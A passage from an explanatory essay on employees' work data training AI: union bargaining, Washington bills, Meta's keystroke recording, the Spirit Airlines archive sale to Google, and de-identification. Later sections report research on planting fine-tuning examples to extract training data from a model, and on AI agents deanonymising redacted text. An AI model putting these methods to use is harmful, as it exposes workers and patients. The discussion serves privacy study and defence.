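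This duty covers monitoring in at least some cases. In 1997, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. A log of how quickly Denise overrides the tool looks similar, particularly if her manager could use it to discipline her.

It is less clear that the clinics would have to bargain before sharing her corrections with a developer. They could argue that sharing them is a business decision about documents they own. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that employers can make some decisions about the direction of their business without bargaining over them, though they must bargain over the effects on employees. A union would answer that training a system to do its members' jobs directly affects their working conditions. That seems right when the employer is tuning its own reply-writer, but it is harder to show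 when one firm's data is only a small part of what a general model is trained on.

Unions have begun to write rules on AI into their contracts. Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and the contract that followed limited how studios could use AI to write scripts. It did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, even though the strikers included some of the best-known and hardest-to-replace workers in the country. The Writers Guild of America only reserved the right to argue that studios may not. In the same year, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) reached an agreement with ZeniMax, a video-game company that Microsoft owns. The company must tell the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks.

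The French newspaper *Le Monde* went further on payment, agreeing with its unions to give journalists a quarter of certain licensing revenue, including money from its deal with OpenAI. French law helped by entitling journalists to a share of what publishers earn from such rights. Published articles are also easier to license than a help-desk worker's edits, because each has a named author and buyers already exist. Denise's union would need a clause that covers ratings, corrections and timings separately, applies to the vendor's own suppliers, and requires the clinics to bargain before any change to the administrator's settings.

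The 1935 act doesn't cover public employees, whose rights depend largely on state law. Washington State law forbids many state agencies to bargain over their use of technology, according to an analysis by the Washington State Legislature. House Bill 1622 would make an exception for AI and require public employers to bargain before they adopt or modify it, if it affects wages, hours or other conditions of employment. According to the Washington State Standard's *Washington lawmakers to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025), the bill passed the House mostly along party lines, stalled in the Senate, and was due to return in 2026. The Washington State Labor Council (2026), the state's union federation, put the right to bargain over AI tools on its agenda for that year.

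### A bill that would ban the sale

Another proposal in Washington would protect private-sector workers without requiring them to bargain. The Worker Data Privacy Act, sponsored by state representative Mary Fosse, would restrict employers from selling or transferring data collected from their workers for AI training. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that it would cover emails and Slack messages, whether the employer wanted to train its own model or somebody else's. It would also prohibit sales of de-identified records. Lawmakers were still trying to advance the bill in early December 2026.

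The bill responds partly to the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' sale of employees' records to Google. Fosse told the *Seattle Times* that state law lets employers treat workers' messages like "scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

Washington has little existing law for the bill to build on. Kaste (2026), in *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*, points out that more than 20 states have passed privacy laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington in 2019, but that Washington never passed one. Even if it had, the law might well have left out employees.

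The bill would cover de-identified records, which the GDPR doesn't. If Denise worked in Washington, her employer might not be able to sell her corrected replies even with every name removed. Whether the bill would stop ordinary feedback from reaching a vendor depends on how lawmakers define a transfer. Sharing data in exchange for free tokens would probably count as a transfer, but if the vendor's software recorded her clicks directly, the vendor could argue that the clinics had transferred nothing.

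The restriction on employers' own models could hurt workers too. A strict ban might stop a company like Airbnb from using feedback from its own support agents to improve its support tool, even if the agents wanted it to. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a union or an elected group of employees approve such uses.

A ban also conflicts with the idea of treating data as labour, although people on the same side of the argument often support both. Lanier and Weyl want a working market in which people get paid, whereas Fosse's bill would close much of that market. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, gave a good reason to close it in a court brief on the Spirit sale, quoted in its *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*. EPIC warned that if employers can sell workers' data, they will want to "collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely".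 Giving workers a share of the money wouldn't remove this incentive. It might strengthen it, because a union whose members were paid for every recorded hour would have less reason to object to the recording.

### People whose job is to train AI

The annotators whom developers and their contractors hire already get paid for producing feedback. Their experience suggests that payment alone doesn't bring much control.

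*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than a third (36%) believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% thought they were training it to replace other people's. The percentages are rough, because the union wants to organise these workers and 160 people may not represent the whole workforce. But the report describes people who openly sell their feedback and still have little say over their work.

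Trainers may also have to accept close monitoring. In October 2026, noyb was filing complaints against Scale AI, a San Francisco company, over how its training platform, Outlier, tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you're working on?* (2026). No regulator had ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the platform collects data about people while they produce data for it, much as Denise's tool times her while she corrects it.

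Many companies that hire trainers treat them as independent contractors, who have no right to bargain under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. They can risk breaking competition law if they agree on a minimum price. The Communications Workers of America complain that non-disclosure agreements make it hard for data workers to speak up together. The people whose work is closest to "data as labor" are therefore among those least able to form the data unions that the idea relies on.

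### Ownership, price and workers without a union

Employers answer that they own what their staff write and have already paid for it. An experienced clerk who shows a new colleague how to calm an angry patient doesn't receive a royalty whenever the colleague does it. On this view, Denise's wage also covers correcting the tool, because that is another way of passing on what she knows.

The answer is right about ownership, which settles what the clinics may do with Denise's reply but not what they should pay the people who write such replies. A car maker owns every car its workers build, and it still has to bargain with their union over how fast the assembly line runs. The comparison with the new colleague is also incomplete, because the colleague works for the same clinics, whereas a vendor can sell what it learned from Denise to every other clinic chain. Employers have a stronger case with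 people who join after the tool arrives, know that it learns from them, and accept the job at the advertised wage. Denise took her job before anyone mentioned training, so the terms changed after she had agreed to them.

Working out how much she should be paid is harder. Suppose ten agents all correct the same wrong refund time. Together they fix the fault, but each correction seems to be worth nothing on its own, because the model would have learned the right time from the other nine. Paying for each correction's individual effect would therefore give the agents nothing, while an equal split would pay the most careful and least careful agents the same.

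Hospitals and unions agree on pay scales even though nobody knows exactly how much one nurse adds to a hospital's income. A union could similarly ask for a small hourly supplement for everyone who uses a tool that learns from its users, or for a share of any discount the employer gets in return for data. Measuring each worker's contribution would require more monitoring, which most unions would rather avoid.

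The available prices for the data itself are low. At the $15 an hour that the median worker in the CWA's survey earned, Denise's 94 seconds would cost a developer about 39 cents. OpenAI's free tokens would be worth less than $16 a year per employee. The savings in labour could be much larger. If all 200 employees answered messages and the tool cut the hours they needed by 12%, as in the researchers' estimate for the software company, the clinics could do without 24 full-time workers. Denise's corrections would account for only a very small part of that saving, since most of it would come from the model and from other people's data. Still, a union would probably be wiser to use its bargaining power to seek job guarantees and bonus targets than a price per correction.

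Most workers have no union to do any of this. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to one, and closer to one in 17 in private companies. Works councils cover fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees. Supporters reply that this is a reason to make organising easier, and the Economic Policy Institute recommends the PRO Act, a federal bill to strengthen unions. Supporters also want laws that don't depend on membership. Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council told the *Seattle Times* that the law should "protect every worker, whether they have a union or not", as Wilkins reports. But a law like Fosse's can only forbid certain uses, and it wouldn't give the clinics' staff anyone to negotiate for them when the vendor adds a new kind of record.

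Even a strong union would usually bargain with the employer rather than the vendor that trains the model. Denise's union would bargain with the clinics, but the vendor would be collecting corrections from thousands of other employers, so losing all 200 of the clinics' employees would hardly affect it. To force a vendor to change how it trains, unions would need to coordinate across an industry or persuade large customers to demand the same terms.

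Workers don't all want the same thing either. In the support study, new agents gained the most from the tool, so they might vote for more training on the top agents' conversations while Carla votes against it. Unions deal with similar conflicts whenever they negotiate over seniority, so this one need not rule out a collective decision. The patient is worse off than the workers because he has no vote at all. If the clinics offered their staff a bonus for letting the vendor train on whole conversations, the staff would be paid partly for his complaint about the blood test.

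## Can employees refuse? The Meta and Spirit Airlines disputes

If Denise doesn't want her corrections to train a model, her simplest option is to refuse. European regulators presume that employees can rarely consent freely, and two American disputes in 2026 show how hard refusing can be. Meta recorded its employees at their computers and told them they couldn't opt out. Spirit Airlines laid off its employees and then sold their emails.

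### Meta's recording programme

Meta wants to build agents, AI programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Its AI models were good at research and coding but struggled with simple tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu.

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to collect examples for training AI tools. The software, part of a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Employees only had to do their normal work. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and wouldn't use the data for anything else, including performance reviews.

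One employee asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," as quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Others worried about their private email because the list of approved apps included Gmail. Bosworth suggested they might not want to check it at work.

That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled. Bosworth had told staff that in future agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. An employee could reasonably conclude that Meta was recording her to make her job unnecessary, and that being seen as difficult might make her more likely to be laid off.

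Meta's tracking covered only its US staff. Platformer explains that European privacy law and worker protections prevent this kind of tracking. This is broadly right, because employees' consent is rarely valid under EU law and German works councils have a strong say over monitoring. But the GDPR doesn't ban all monitoring of employees, and European law doesn't explain why Meta also left out its staff in Asia. Meta's European employees still aren't fully protected, since a screenshot taken in California could include a message from a colleague in Dublin.

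Meta's defenders can point out that the company owns the laptops, and that American law generally lets private employers monitor their own equipment. An agent that uses computers also needs examples of people using them, and volunteers might not have been typical users. But Meta could have paid people to demonstrate common skills such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, with the confidential parts removed. Those contractors could refuse, but their former employers and colleagues, whose work may also be in the files, probably never heard about the request.

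### A half-hour pause, then a suspension

Meta's employees started a petition against the programme. They feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help to replace them. By June 3, more than 1,500 had signed, and Meta had "backed off a little", as Toohey (2026) put it in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026) wrote in *'We have heard your concerns'* that Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption request.

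A pause works only if the employee knows that something sensitive is coming. She can pause before she opens her tax return, but not before a colleague unexpectedly writes to her about his divorce. If Meta allowed consecutive pauses, an employee who wanted no recording during an eight-hour day would have to press the button 16 times. Even then, her messages could appear in screenshots from the computers of colleagues who hadn't paused.

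The petition's supporters said the pause didn't go far enough and told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". More than 1,800 employees eventually signed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). If 8,000 people were 10% of the workforce, Meta had about 80,000 employees, so just over 2% signed. That share is small, but the 80,000 includes people outside the United States whom Meta wasn't recording, and those it was recording had to sign a complaint about their employer while it was cutting jobs.

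Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported on June 22, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had suspended the programme.

For two months Meta resisted demands to end the programme, and it suspended the programme only after the security failure. The petition more plausibly led to the 30-minute pause and the exemptions than to the suspension. It may also have made it harder for Meta to fix the access settings and carry on as before.

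Meta said it had suspended the programme rather than cancelled it, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. Business Standard still described the programme as suspended on September 15. By then, Meta hadn't explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them. Making the programme optional in future would not give employees a choice about the keystrokes Meta had already collected that spring.

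### Spirit Airlines sells its archive

Spirit, an American low-cost airline, stopped flying on May 2, 2026, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. Its bankruptcy estate then auctioned the company's internal records to help pay its debts.

The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* (2026) examines the sale agreement filed on August 14. Google wanted Spirit's archive for training AI. The archive included 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, about 38 million stored files, 667,563 requests to the IT department, and payroll and tax records. An archive like this can link a request for help to the emails about it, an engineer's change and the result. AI agents need such linked records to learn from and can't find them on public websites.

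Google opened the bidding at $5 million. Mercor, a company that supplies data for AI, offered $5.2 million, and later $7 million if it could take the raw data and anonymise it itself. Google won with a bid of $10 million, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Mercor remained the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

Nobody had asked the people who wrote the messages. Members and staff of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, found the plan "buried" in a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. Spirit filed the agreement on a Friday, and written objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday.

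The union objected to the sale that Tuesday, Gizmodo reported, although The Next Web, comparing the sale with Meta's programme, wrote, "An estate has nobody left to object." The court postponed Wednesday's hearing to September 9, according to ch-aviation, an aviation news service.

### What the union asked for

The union wanted the court to exclude all flight attendants' data as a condition of the deal, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*. It told the court that it did not want to undo the auction or keep the estate from making money from data, according to Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*. It objected that the agreement's privacy clauses were written for customers, while "its payload is disproportionately employee-facing". Spirit had held back 97.5 million customer profiles and nearly 31 million call recordings, but the employees'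 time cards and tax forms were for sale.

Google replied that it had no interest in personal information and that a third party would de-identify the records before Google received them. Under the August agreement, though, Google could choose that third party and would pay for the work.

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, add that neither the union nor the employees could have enforced a promise from Google not to re-identify anyone, because the contract was between Google and Spirit. Both are lawyers at EPIC, which supported the union in court. They also argue that employees who accepted a job at Spirit couldn't have imagined that their messages would train AI. This is clearly true of staff hired decades ago, and the employee records go back to 1986. It is less obvious for people who joined in 2025, but even they probably didn't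 expect Spirit to go bankrupt and sell their messages.

The court also heard from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an official who advises on the sale of customers' data in a bankruptcy. The ombudsman reported on October 5 that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. American bankruptcy law has no similar official for employees, so the flight attendants depended on their union to raise the matter.

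Three days later, 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to halt the deal. They argued that removing names doesn't necessarily make a dataset anonymous. If the companies went ahead, the lawmakers wanted them to listen to former employees about the de-identification, leave out as much employee information as possible, limit how Google could use the rest, and hold an independent review (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

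### The November settlement

The flight attendants' union withdrew its objection on November 9. Other unions withdrew theirs too, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. In return, Google agreed to leave out employees' health and medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. The unions also got a stricter de-identification process than Google and Spirit had planned, and an independent agent, chosen in consultation with them, will check the results.

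Google must treat the Spirit Airlines data as confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to re-identify anyone, according to Shepardson's *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (2026).

These terms resemble what the lawmakers had asked for, but their letter's effect is hard to judge. The union was already negotiating, and by October 12 Spirit had agreed to exclude medical records and drug tests. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) credits other unions and public-interest groups alongside the AFA.

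Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17. He found that the procedures for de-identifying and preparing the data complied with data-protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Experts had said that the union's objection raised new legal questions, according to Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*. Because the two sides settled, the judge no longer had to decide whether employees can keep their messages out of such a sale.

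The union asked for all flight attendants' data to be excluded but got only the most sensitive kinds excluded. There is a separate dispute over whether de-identification protects the people in the remaining data. The published terms show no way for former employees to withdraw their own emails.

### Less than two cents a message

Google is paying $10 million for 600 million emails and Teams messages, or about 1.7 cents each. A data worker earning the surveyed median wage of $15 an hour makes that much in four seconds. The price per message is even lower because the $10 million also covers the files, the software code and the flight records, but the August agreement required Google to pay separately for the de-identification.

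The $10 million goes to Spirit's estate, which said it was trying to maximise value for its creditors. The reported settlement includes no payment for data to the 17,000 people who lost their jobs. An equal split would have given each of them about $588.

Some of them may still receive part of the money, because Spirit owes them wages. The union's president, Sara Nelson, said in August that flight attendants were still waiting for their accrued vacation and sick pay. Former employees have also sued over the sudden layoffs, since federal law requires 60 days' notice. Spirit's lawyer has said the company owes little or nothing on that claim. Debts of this kind that arise after a bankruptcy begins are usually paid before older ones. But Bloomberg Government's *Spirit Layoff Suit Puts Spotlight on Labor Rights in Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the unions' warning that the estate may be unable to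 pay even these in full.

So a flight attendant could receive some of Google's money as a creditor, but the amount would not depend on how much she had written. This may help explain why the union was willing to let the sale go ahead. If the estate is short of money, union members have an interest in a high price for the archive as well as in their privacy. Mercor's offers suggest that these interests can conflict, because it bid $1.8 million more when it could have the raw data. Some of the increase may have come from bidding against Google.

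### How far the cases apply to a help-desk tool

Meta recorded people using ordinary programs, and Spirit's archive consisted largely of messages between people. Both datasets can teach a model how people work, but few of the records are feedback data, meaning judgements on an AI tool's output.

At Meta the employer was also the developer, so employees could complain directly to the people who had designed the programme. If Denise complained to her manager, the clinics would have to raise it with the vendor, which might have to raise it with a separate developer. Each could truthfully tell her that another company was involved. But the clinics might take her side, at least over patients' complaints. Meta's employees had no such ally, because their employer was the one that wanted the data.

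Spirit's sale was a single event with a price, a hearing and a judge. Data from a help-desk tool leaves every day under a setting that an administrator may have changed years ago, and no court filing lists it. Denise's union would therefore have no sale to delay. Spirit's former staff were also in an unusual position because they could object without risking their jobs but could no longer strike.

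Still, Meta's experience is another reason for vendors not to treat an unchanged setting as agreement. Employees could not opt out in April and May, so none did, yet by early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme.

Individual refusal also works badly when the data comes from conversations. Even if a Spirit mechanic could have deleted every email he sent, he would still have appeared in his colleagues' replies. If Denise opted out of her tool's training programme but the nurse working on the same complaint didn't, the vendor could still get the patient's message and perhaps Denise's notes on it. A rule that covered the whole conversation would protect her better.

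Timing probably matters, though neither company's employees could do much about it. Meta's staff got their first concession after about six weeks of recording, and Spirit's got theirs after decades of emails. Denise's best chance to refuse is before the clinics switch the tool on, when they haven't yet collected any data and can still choose another vendor.

### Which ways of refusing worked

| Way of refusing | What employees got | What they didn't get |
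|---|---|---|
| Individual objection at Meta | Nothing in April; from June, half-hour pauses and the chance to request an exemption | A guaranteed right to opt out |
| Petition at Meta | Probably the pauses and exemptions, and perhaps the later promise of a choice | Permanent cancellation, or an account of how Meta had used the data |
| Union objection at Spirit | Exclusion of the most sensitive records, stricter de-identification and a say in who checks it | Exclusion of all flight attendants' data, or payment for it |
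| Court proceedings over Spirit | Time to negotiate, and a judge's review of the de-identification procedures | A ruling on whether employees can refuse |

The union achieved the most, but it needed the court. The judge approved the sale 90 days after the first planned hearing, and an estate that wants to pay its debts and close has good reason to avoid such delays. Without a hearing to postpone, a letter from the union to Google might have got the same polite answer that the lawmakers got. But the court might have approved the original agreement in August if the union hadn't spotted it.

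The petition at Meta won something even though it had no legal force, probably because the company needs its engineers and was getting bad publicity. A petition by 1,800 call-centre workers would probably not have the same effect on an employer that could easily replace them.

If Platformer is right about Europe, the law did more for Meta's European employees than any of these methods did for the Americans. The Europeans didn't have to sign a petition or ask for an exemption, because Meta never installed the software on their computers. A law that applies before collection starts also protects people who are too busy or too frightened to object. But it would also prevent willing employees from taking part if their consent were the only available legal basis for the recording.

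### How to tell whether consent is free

If Meta restarted the programme as a voluntary one and 90% of its US employees joined, that alone would prove very little. They might have joined because they liked the idea, because they hadn't read the message, or because they remembered the layoffs and were afraid to refuse.

The most direct evidence would be what happens to people who refuse. Meta could compare their pay, appraisals and promotions a year later with those of colleagues who agreed. The two groups would need similar jobs and similar earlier ratings, since employees who refuse may differ in other ways. If those who refused were twice as likely to lose their jobs, nobody should call the agreement free. Better still, a works council, a union or an outside firm could keep the list of who refused, so that managers never found out.

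An anonymous survey would help show whether people are hiding their views. For example, if 350 of a company's 1,000 employees say in the survey that they would rather not take part, but only 50 opt out, the other 300 may be afraid or may never have opened the settings page. The company could find out which by requiring everyone to answer yes or no to taking part. If about 350 say no, most of the gap was inertia. If the number stays near 50, fear is a more likely explanation, and the company should worry about its consent forms.

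It could also look at who refuses. People on probation, or whose visas depend on their jobs, have more to lose than permanent staff. If 30% of permanent staff refuse and only 5% of people on probation do, the risk to their jobs probably explains part of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because newer employees may also be younger and less bothered by monitoring software.

Finally, employees who refuse must still be able to do their jobs. At the clinics, Denise would need the same help-desk tool with the training switched off, and no target that only people with the full version can meet. A bonus for taking part would complicate this, because anyone who refused would lose money. A $20 gift card is unlikely to change many minds, but a bonus worth a tenth of Denise's salary would.

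Few employers have a reason to collect this evidence, because they may not like the result. Meta has a better opportunity than most because it has already indicated that it would make the programme optional. It could publish how many people decline and what happens to them afterwards.

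## Does removing names and pooling data protect workers and firms?

Even when employees can't easily refuse, a vendor can promise that nobody will know whose data it used. Atlassian removes names and email addresses and pools customers' data before using it, and Google said it would receive Spirit's records only after a third party had de-identified them. Some de-identification techniques protect people far better than others.

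### Removing names or replacing them with codes

The simplest technique is to delete direct identifiers such as names and account numbers, but the remaining details can still identify someone, as with the patient's double charge. The time of the chat could also identify Denise if she works the Tuesday evening shift alone.

A vendor can instead replace each name with a code, so that Denise becomes Worker 4471 in every record. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. The data stays useful because a model can still learn from a sequence of actions by one worker, such as asking for a shorter draft, rejecting it and writing her own. But the code also links everything Denise wrote, so one message that identifies her can reveal that she wrote the others. Anyone with the list matching codes to names can undo the pseudonymisation immediately.

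### Keeping only common phrases

Atlassian drops rare phrases from the patterns it collects. A simple rule of this kind keeps a phrase only if at least *k* customers use it. In this invented example, *k* is 20:

| Phrase | Customers who use it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| "refund within ten working days" | 340 | Yes |
| "complaint about the radiation safety officer" | 45 | Yes |
| "phone the branch before Thursday" | 1 | No |
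| The patient's full name | 1 | No |

The rule hides Denise's tip and the patient's name, and the vendor doesn't have to guess in advance which phrases are sensitive.

The rule gives less protection to someone with a distinctive job. Each of the 45 customers may have only one radiation safety officer, so anyone who learns that a particular clinic used the phrase can tell whom the complaint was about. The rule also counts customers rather than authors, so if a freelance consultant pastes the same unusual sentence into reports for 25 clients, the vendor keeps it even though only one person wrote it.

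A rival could exploit the threshold too. Suppose it suspects the clinics plan to buy a company called Northgate. It opens 19 free accounts and types "Northgate acquisition" into each. If the phrase then appears among the vendor's suggestions, at least one real customer must have used it.

### Reporting only totals

An average over 10,000 workers reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but an average over two can let one worker figure out the other's result. Suppose Denise and one colleague work the evening shift, and together they average 80 seconds per correction. If he knows that his own average is 66 seconds, he can calculate that hers is 94, assuming they made the same number of corrections.

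Vendors can refuse to show figures for groups smaller than ten, but a manager could still work out one worker's figure by comparing two groups that are large enough to report. If a team of 11 rejected 240 drafts and the ten people on the day shift rejected 205 of them, the manager can subtract to find that Denise, the eleventh, rejected 35.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from such comparisons. It adds random noise to a calculation, so that the result would be almost as likely with or without one person's data. Formally, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

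Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without that data. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little.

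The vendor can defend against the rival with 19 accounts by treating each customer as the "person" in the definition. It adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to the number of customers using the phrase, and keeps the phrase if the noisy total is at least 20. The true total is 20 if the clinics use the phrase and 19 if only the rival's accounts do.

| ε | Chance of keeping the phrase if the clinics don't use it | Chance if they do |
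|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 50% |

At ε = 10, seeing the phrase practically proves the rival's suspicion, while at ε = 0.1 the rival learns almost nothing from it. The noise also makes the vendor wrongly drop half the phrases that exactly 20 customers use. To train a model this way, a developer limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to every update, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

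A customer should ask what the ε covers. If the clinics' data affects 50 phrase counts, each with ε = 1, the guarantee for all 50 together may weaken to ε = 50. The vendor also has to specify whether the guarantee protects a message, a worker or a firm. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each message weakens to ε = 10 for someone who wrote ten messages, and it is weaker still for Denise, who writes hundreds.

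### Identifying people from what they write

Language models have made it much cheaper to identify people from text that doesn't name them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and got 25 wrong, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most people.

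The method also worked on text about work. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 who had discussed their past research and judged that it had identified nine.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested defences against such attacks. They had a language model write 822 interviews about AI at work, based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, so they knew the right answer for each interview. The best models named about 48% of these people. Wen and Li then tried several ways of editing 143 interviews in which at least one model had already succeeded. These are the averages across 12 model set-ups:

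| Treatment of the interview | People identified |
|---|---|
| No further editing | 75.1% |
| Software masks names and other named entities | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds and removes revealing passages | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |

Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the most successful model still identified 85.3% of the people. The masking software looks for names, but a job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone just as well. Replacing true details with false ones protected people better, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A vendor that did this might also train its own model on errors, such as the wrong refund time.

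These percentages don't apply to ordinary workers, because everyone in the test had a public profile and the 143 interviews left out anyone no model had found. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks, but they couldn't confirm the identities.

For a stranger searching the web, Denise is probably closer to the 3.4% than to the 75.1%. Her manager has a much easier task because there are only 200 employees to consider and the manager has a copy of the shift rota. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With 90% of their guesses correct, they found 68.3% of the matches when there were 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when there were 89,000.

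The risk also grows the longer a vendor stores de-identified text, because newer models can be better at identifying people despite the masking. On the 143 interviews before the extra editing, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

### Getting training examples back out of a model

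Someone without access to the stored text may be able to recover some of it from a model trained on it. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four models on about 5,000 mathematics and coding examples. Acting as outsiders who could see only a model's replies, they repeatedly asked for "a question about" various topics. In one test, the model reproduced 2.38% of its training questions almost word for word.

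The attack worked better when the outsider had also contributed training data. Furukawa and Oprea planted 50 examples in which a user asks for a question on a topic and receives one. After the model trained on these, the share of other people's questions that it reproduced rose to 8.84%. In a set of 5,000 questions, that would be about 440 instead of 120. Even the best filter they tried missed most of the planted examples. A vendor that learns from all its customers by default may be accepting examples from anyone who opens an account, including a rival clinic chain.

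The experiments used exam-style questions rather than help-desk chats, and the main ones trained the models to reproduce the questions as well as the answers. A model trained only on the replies might leak fewer patients' messages, but it could still leak Denise's replies. Defences are also improving. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that extraction was feasible but also proposed a defence against its own attack that caused little loss of performance.

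### When coded data is still personal data

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether data remains personal when the recipient has only codes instead of names. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them.

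In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that coded data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases. If the codes prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them. The court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, and sent the case back to the lower court.

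The ruling interpreted the data-protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data the same way. Suppose the clinics replace the names in the chats with codes, send the chats to a developer, and keep the list that matches codes to names. If the developer can't reasonably identify anyone, Denise and the patient may have no GDPR right to make it stop using or erase the chats. The clinics would still have to tell both of them in advance that the developer would receive the data.

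A help-desk vendor would find it harder to benefit from the ruling because Denise logs in to its software under her own name. If AI agents can now name the author of a text for a few dollars, even a separate developer can't easily argue that it has no reasonable way to find out who wrote it.

### The safeguards for Spirit's records

The August agreement for Spirit's archive required the de-identified data to meet the standard in California's privacy act, and health-related material to meet a federal standard. The Next Web reported that the agreement also required "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person stay linked. An employee could therefore appear under the same pseudonym in emails, IT requests, code changes and payroll.

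Removing names can protect people less when many of their records stay linked together. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. While keeping 90% of their guesses correct, they matched 3.1% of users when only one film appeared in both profiles, and 48.1% when ten or more did. Spirit's archive also holds long histories, with an average of 1,250 emails per account.

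The November settlement reduced the risk, partly by excluding more records. According to *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, it also excludes payroll information, performance reviews and grievance filings. Excluding a record protects people better than editing it, because nobody can re-identify people from a file that Google never received. But Google still gets millions of emails and Teams chats, and employees write to each other about drug tests and grievances, so the software also has to recognise those passages among 600 million messages.

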